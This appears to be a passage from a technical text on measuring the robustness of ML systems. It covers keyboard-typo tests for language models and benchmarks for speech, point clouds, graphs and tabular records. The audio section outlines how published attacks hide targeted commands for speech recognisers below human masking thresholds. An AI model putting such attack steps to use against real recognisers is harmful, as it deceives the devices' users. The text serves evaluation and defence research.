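A test of ordinary typing errors can choose the errors at random. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built MulTypo, a typo generator for 12 languages. It replaces letters with neighbours on the local keyboard, inserts or deletes letters, and swaps adjacent letters typed with different hands. The chance of an error in a word is proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to contain one as a four-letter word. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged because altering them could change the correct answer.

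MulTypo bases its errors on each language's keyboard layout, which made them more believable in most languages. English readers judged an average of 10.0 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 from a simpler program that ignored the layout. In Arabic, MulTypo scored slightly lower than the simpler program, 6.0 to 6.6.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. A typo rate of 10%, or two errors in a 20-word question, lowered the average score of the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model by 9.9% of its original value and that of the largest by 3.7%. The Qwen models lost between 5.7% and 8.2%, and the loss did not shrink steadily with size. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the results may not apply to the leading systems.

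Typos lowered scores more on some tasks than on others. At a 10% typo rate, Qwen models' scores hardly changed on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On multiple-choice reading questions, their average score fell from just over 50 to about 45. Mathematical reasoning scores fell most at high rates, and the pattern also held on competition problems from 2025 and 2026. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text but did not make models more robust to typos.

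The source of the errors also matters. For one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with the simpler program and with errors from Wikipedia's edit history:

| Typo rate | Maths score, simple errors | Maths score, MulTypo | Maths score, Wikipedia errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 38.8 | 16.4 |

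When 10% of words contain errors, MulTypo does about as much damage as the Wikipedia errors, and the simple errors do more. At 70%, MulTypo does by far the least damage. This may be partly because the Wikipedia collection includes words replaced by others with a different meaning, which are not typing errors. Few people mistype 70% of their words, so the 10% results are the most relevant to ordinary use.

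MulTypo models only physical keyboards. Touchscreens produce different slips, and automatic correction can turn a misspelling into the wrong word. Speech transcription and machine translation also tend to produce correctly spelled errors. A program that transcribes "can't" as "can" makes only two character edits but reverses the meaning. A translation program may replace most of the words and keep the meaning. Neither edit distance nor a keyboard model separates harmless changes from harmful ones, so testing these systems requires samples of their own errors, with human-checked labels.

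## Sound, point clouds, graphs and tabular records

For photographs and text, researchers mostly have to ask people which changes count as small. For sound, they can use measurements from hearing research of which sounds listeners miss. For laser scans, they can use the scanners' known faults, and for a bank's records, the written rules the records follow. Graphs, such as networks of citations or friendships, have no comparable standard, so researchers usually just count the edits.

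### Hiding changes under louder sounds

A loud tone can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. For example, a 60-decibel (dB) tone at 1 kHz raises the level at which other sounds near 1 kHz become audible. Listening experiments have measured these levels, called masking thresholds, and MP3 encoders use them to determine which details to discard.

An attacker can instead add sound below the thresholds. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, did this to make a speech recogniser output a sentence of their choice:

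1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and compute the energy at each frequency.
2. Find the loud peaks in each window. From these and the quietest sounds that people can hear in silence, calculate a masking threshold θ(k) for every frequency k.
3. Compute the level p(k) of the added sound at each frequency, and average the penalty max(0, p(k) − θ(k)) over all frequencies.

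If the threshold is 40 dB, an added component at 35 dB costs nothing and one at 46 dB costs 6. The penalty has a usable gradient wherever the added sound is too loud, so the attack can minimise

loss for the target sentence + α · penalty.

Minimising both parts from the start proved difficult, so the attack first finds a small change within an ℓ∞ limit that produces the target sentence. It then removes the limit and adds the penalty, raising α while the change still produces the target sentence and lowering α when it doesn't. The final change may have a larger ℓ∞ norm than the first and still be harder to hear, because louder sounds mask it.

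Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, had instead used the thresholds to scale the gradient. They multiplied it at each time and frequency by factors between 0 and 1, one of which depends on how far the added sound is below the threshold. With a threshold of 40 dB, a component at 35 dB can still grow, while one at 46 dB gets a factor of zero. With a tolerance λ of 20 dB, the component at 46 dB can grow too.

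The attack depended heavily on this tolerance. After 500 steps on speech recordings, the recogniser's word error rate, measured against the target sentence, was 2% without any thresholds, 11% with a tolerance of 40 dB and 138% with no tolerance. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words also count as errors. More steps made the attack more successful, and with up to 5,000 it produced the exact target in 98 of 100 attempts on speech with a tolerance of 40 dB, and in 91 of 100 on music with no tolerance.

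Neither method enforces a fixed budget, and nor does StAdv, but the thresholds could supply one. They are fixed for a given recording, and each caps the strength of one frequency in one window, so the changes that stay within all of them form a convex set. Projecting onto that set would be harder than clipping pixels, because the windows overlap and correcting one also changes its neighbours.

### What listeners heard

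Qin and colleagues' attack produced the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings they tried. They compared it with an earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which limits the ℓ∞ norm and was just as successful. The 80 people they recruited online listened through headphones and could replay each clip.

| Share of answers (%) | Unaltered audio | ℓ∞ attack | Masked attack | Masked attack for rooms |
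|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19 | 66 | 23 | 83 |
| Chose the original as more natural | – | 82 | 66 | 89 |
| Called the clip identical to the original | 85 | 24 | 76 | 29 |

*Results from Qin and colleagues. The last column comes from a separate study, in which listeners heard noise in only 6% of unaltered clips.*

When people heard a single clip, they reported noise in the masked attack about as often as in unaltered audio. When they could compare it with the original, they did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The masked changes are therefore nearly inaudible. In the same test, people easily noticed the attack limited by ℓ∞, so ℓ∞ is a poor measure of what people hear.

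Schönherr and colleagues tested whether people could still understand the altered speech. Their 22 listeners made errors on 12.59% of words in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones, and nobody could make out the hidden commands. In a separate test of sound quality, 27 listeners rated attacks that used the thresholds significantly higher than attacks that didn't, but usually rated the originals higher still. Only one altered recording, of birdsong, often scored about as well as its original.

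These results apply to audio files fed directly into the recogniser. When Qin and colleagues simulated the echoes of a room, their masked attack never succeeded. They then optimised the change over many random rooms, which raised success in new simulated rooms to 63%. Adding the masking penalty to this version worked for about four in five recordings, with a success rate of about 50%, but listeners heard noise in 83% of the clips. An attacker who plays the sound through a loudspeaker therefore loses most of the benefit of masking. *Imperio* (2019) later reported successful attacks through real loudspeakers, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. Its method can work with or without hearing thresholds.

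### Noise levels and speech benchmarks

Masking thresholds cover only sounds people can't hear, but most common corruptions of speech are audible. Researchers usually measure added noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the speech with that of the noise. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times as much energy as the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Requiring a minimum SNR is the same as setting an ℓ2 budget proportional to the loudness of the recording, so projection is as easy as for images.

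SNR is also as crude a measure as ℓ2. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) reports that the same SNR can lead to very different numbers of errors, depending on the sentence, the noise source and the model. It therefore estimates a separate critical SNR for each pair of recording and noise.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tests speech recognisers on 114 kinds of altered speech, including noise, echo, changes of speed, and PGD attacks limited by SNR. Its main measure is the increase in word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. For everything except attacks, it divides this increase by an estimate of how much the sound quality fell, much as mCE divides by AlexNet's errors.

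The models again ranked differently under common corruptions than under attack. The large version of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, had the best adjusted score on common corruptions, at 13.0, compared with 42.4 for the large version of the older Wav2Vec 2.0. Under attacks designed for each recording, however, Whisper's error rate rose by 53.6 points and Wav2Vec's by 31.1. Kaufmann and colleagues found a similar reversal for images.

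In more recent benchmarks, simple changes have caused large losses in performance. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) altered recordings of real speech in four languages and tested seven recognisers, including Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Corruption | English, read aloud | English, conversation | Korean, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
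| Echo | 9.5 | 31.9 | 46.6 |
| Distant microphone | 15.8 | 26.0 | 40.1 |
| Landline compression | 10.4 | 20.5 | 24.8 |
| Clipped loud sounds | 15.6 | 30.6 | 46.6 |
| Short bursts of noise between stretches of speech | 6.7 | 87.6 | 140.5 |

*Average error rates (%) of the seven systems, from Tay and colleagues. They count words in English and characters in Korean.*

The bursts of noise last at most 0.4 seconds and don't cover any speech, so a listener can ignore them, but recognisers often output words nobody said. Gemini 3 Pro's average error rate was 3.8% on clean read speech but 61.2% on conversations with these bursts. Human annotators had an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from the benchmark, so most of the speech was still intelligible. That average doesn't show whether people also struggled with a particular corruption.

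Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, found that loud noise can do less harm than missing sound. They compared nine speech recognisers on recordings of people in the United States reading set sentences. With noise at an SNR of 0 dB, the word error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 4.7% to 7.4%, and that of Whisper Large V3 from 7.8% to 12.1%. Silencing 30% of each recording raised the rates to 33.9% and 36.8%. Some of those errors are unavoidable because silencing removes some words entirely.

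Inserting silence without removing any speech barely affected the Qwen3 and Canary recognisers, but Whisper's and Granite's errors rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence. Neither SNR nor a masking threshold usefully measures the size of such a pause. A tester can instead search over the pause's length and position, as with rotations of a photograph.

Tests are also more realistic when they alter real recordings rather than generated speech. Tay and colleagues had a speech generator read the transcripts of children's recordings in a child's voice. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on the generated speech and 21.7% on the real recordings. The generator didn't reproduce the children's hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

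### Point clouds and sensor faults

A laser scanner records an object as a point cloud, a list of positions in space. The points have no fixed order and their number can change, so a program can't subtract one cloud from another as it does with pixels. It can instead match each point to the nearest point in the other cloud. Two common measures for clouds P and Q do this:

- **Chamfer distance:** the average distance from each point in P to its nearest point in Q, plus the average from each point in Q to its nearest point in P. Many programs square the distances first.
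- **Hausdorff distance:** the largest of all these nearest-point distances.

Neither measure pairs the points one to one, unlike a Wasserstein distance between clouds of equal size. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 points, with neighbouring points about 0.1 apart.

| Change | Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| One point moves to a place 1 away from all the others | about 0.001 | 1 |
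| Every point moves by 0.02 | about 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 50 points go missing, leaving gaps of 0.1 on average and 0.2 at most | 0.005 | 0.2 |

The right measure depends on the fault. Dust or a reflection can add a few stray points to a scan, but the object usually stays recognisable. Chamfer distance suits this fault because it stays small, whereas a Hausdorff limit that allowed the stray points would also let every other point move a distance of 1. Hausdorff distance is better suited to small measurement errors that affect every point. A Chamfer limit of 0.04 would allow these errors, but it would also let an attacker move more than 30 points a distance of 1, perhaps enough to add a new part to the object.

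An attacker can easily stay within a Hausdorff budget ε by keeping each point within ε of its starting place. Projection then pulls each point back separately, although this excludes some changes the budget allows, such as adding points. Chamfer distance has no such simple projection, but it works well as a penalty because every point contributes to its gradient, whereas the Hausdorff gradient depends only on the pair of points that sets the maximum. Both distances are quick to compute, since comparing two clouds of 1,000 points takes about a million distance calculations.

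Both can also overstate a rotation. Turning an object by 10° moves a point 1 unit from the axis by about 0.17 units but doesn't change the object's shape. Corruption benchmarks therefore include rotation as a separate change instead of relying on one distance. The seven corruptions in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022) are stretching, small rotations, random jitter, and the loss or addition of points, either throughout the cloud or in clusters. The benchmark limits rotations to small angles because scanners mostly capture objects from common viewpoints.

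*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) introduced ModelNet40-C, which scores models by error rate on a test set 75 times as large as the clean one. Developers may train on similar corruptions if they disclose doing so, but the seven-corruption benchmark forbids such training. Both benchmarks start from ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 classes. The original clouds are therefore perfectly clean and the sensor faults are simulated, so good scores still need checking against real scans.

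### Edge budgets in graphs

A graph consists of nodes, such as scientific papers, and edges between them, such as citations. A graph neural network labels a node, for instance with a paper's subject, using information about the node and its neighbours. Attacks on these networks are usually limited in how many edges they can add or delete, at one node or in the whole graph. The attacker searches among discrete changes, as in attacks on text.

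Most nodes have few edges, so an attacker with a small budget of edge changes can replace all of a node's connections. Cora, a standard citation graph, has 5,278 edges. A budget of 5% for the whole graph allows 263 changes, which an attacker may concentrate on a few nodes. Some researchers also require the attack to preserve the number of nodes with one edge, two edges and so on. But Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two edges can rewire an entire graph without changing these numbers.

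People can't judge by eye whether a node in a large graph still deserves its label. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated graphs from a formula that let them calculate each node's most likely class before and after an attack. They treated a change in this class as a change in the true label. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes, and a node had on average about three edges to its own class and fewer than one to the other. Each node also had numerical features whose averages differed between the classes.

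| Edges added to the node | Weak features | Strong features | Almost perfect features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Two more than it already had | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

*Share of nodes (%) whose most likely class changed, from Gosch and colleagues. Using features alone, the best possible classifier would label 68.4%, 92.6% and 99.3% of nodes correctly.*

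When node features are weak, adding three edges changes the most likely class of almost half the nodes. A model perfectly robust to three edge changes would therefore keep the wrong label on many nodes. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness, and it matches the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues found in image classifiers. In an extreme case, a model that ignores edges never changes its answer under an edge attack, but it also uses none of the information in the edges.

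All the graph neural networks tested were over-robust. For one standard type on graphs with weak features, 30.3% of the robustness measured with a deliberately weak attack came after the most likely class had changed, compared with 11.4% for Nettack, a stronger attack. Combining the network with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges, reduced the weak-attack share to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. With strong attacks, conventional scores ranked models in the same order as scores that accounted for label changes.

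Gosch and colleagues also proved that robustness and accuracy don't have to conflict when a model classifies one new node. The most accurate possible classifier is also perfectly robust if the test counts only changes that preserve the node's most likely class.

However, the most likely class isn't always the true label. In these synthetic graphs, the program assigns each node a class before it draws any edges, and adding edges later doesn't change it. A fraudster who befriends ten honest users is still a fraudster, even if the new connections make them look more likely to be honest. A fraud detector should keep its original answer, but this test would count that as over-robust. The test makes more sense where connections help define the label, as with community membership.

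The evidence from real graphs is also indirect because nobody knows the formula that generates them. On Cora-ML, a citation graph, the median node with a single edge kept its predicted label through more than ten edge changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust.

### Rules and costs in tabular records

A bank may decide on a loan from a row of fields such as age, income, debt and monthly repayment. A small numerical change to one field may be unrealistic. Lowering an applicant's age from 41 to 40 may be tiny under any norm, but a person's age can't decrease. An interest-free loan of 12,000 euros over 24 months has a monthly repayment of 500 euros. An attacker who extends the loan to 36 months must also reduce the repayment to about 333 euros to keep the record consistent.

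A realistic change to a tabular record must be feasible. Fields that depend on each other must agree, some fields may only increase, and others must be whole numbers or come from a fixed list. A program can check these rules without human raters, which is an advantage over images. Enforcing them during a PGD attack is harder than checking them. Clipping can enforce a minimum age, but if the attack changes the length of a loan, it also has to recalculate the repayment. Fields such as occupation have no small steps between values, so changing them requires a discrete search.

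A record can pass every rule above and still be implausible, because some permitted combinations are very rare, such as a 19-year-old with an income of two million euros. The rules also don't measure how hard a change is to make.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that, in applications such as fraud detection, an attacker's costs can matter more than whether anyone notices the change. Attackers may also gain more from some successful attacks than from others. The paper develops attacks and defences that account for these costs and gains, for example when an attacker has a fixed financial budget. It reports that they are effective on three datasets.

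Suppose a fraudster can make a payment look safer by using a new email address for 1 euro, renting a local internet connection for 5 euros, or buying an old account for 40 euros. For a 30-euro payment, the first two changes are worth making, even together, but the old account costs too much. For a 500-euro payment, all three are worth making. A budget that counts changed fields would treat the three changes as equal and ignore the value of the payment. A cost budget is more realistic, but the defender has to estimate the prices, which can change.

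A change that is easy to make may also change the true label. A loan applicant who pays off a debt to raise their credit score may become more likely to repay the loan. If so, a model that then approves the loan has responded correctly to new information. An applicant who only hides the debt has changed the record but not the risk. A test therefore has to distinguish changes in the person's circumstances from changes in how the record describes them.

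*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) compares more than 200 models on five tasks from finance, healthcare and security. It attacks them with CAA, which combines gradient steps with a discrete search, and tests seven defences based on methods for images. It also adds hundreds of thousands of realistic synthetic records to the real datasets, so that developers can compare models trained with and without them.

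Feasibility rules leave an attacker fewer options, but if the attack ignores the rules during its search, its measured success can fall much further than it should. Muthukumar and colleagues' test of PD had this weakness. Suppose an attack fools a model on 90 of 100 records, but 80 of those altered records break a rule. Discarding the 80 leaves a success rate of 10%, while an attack that followed the rules from the start might find feasible changes for 50 records.
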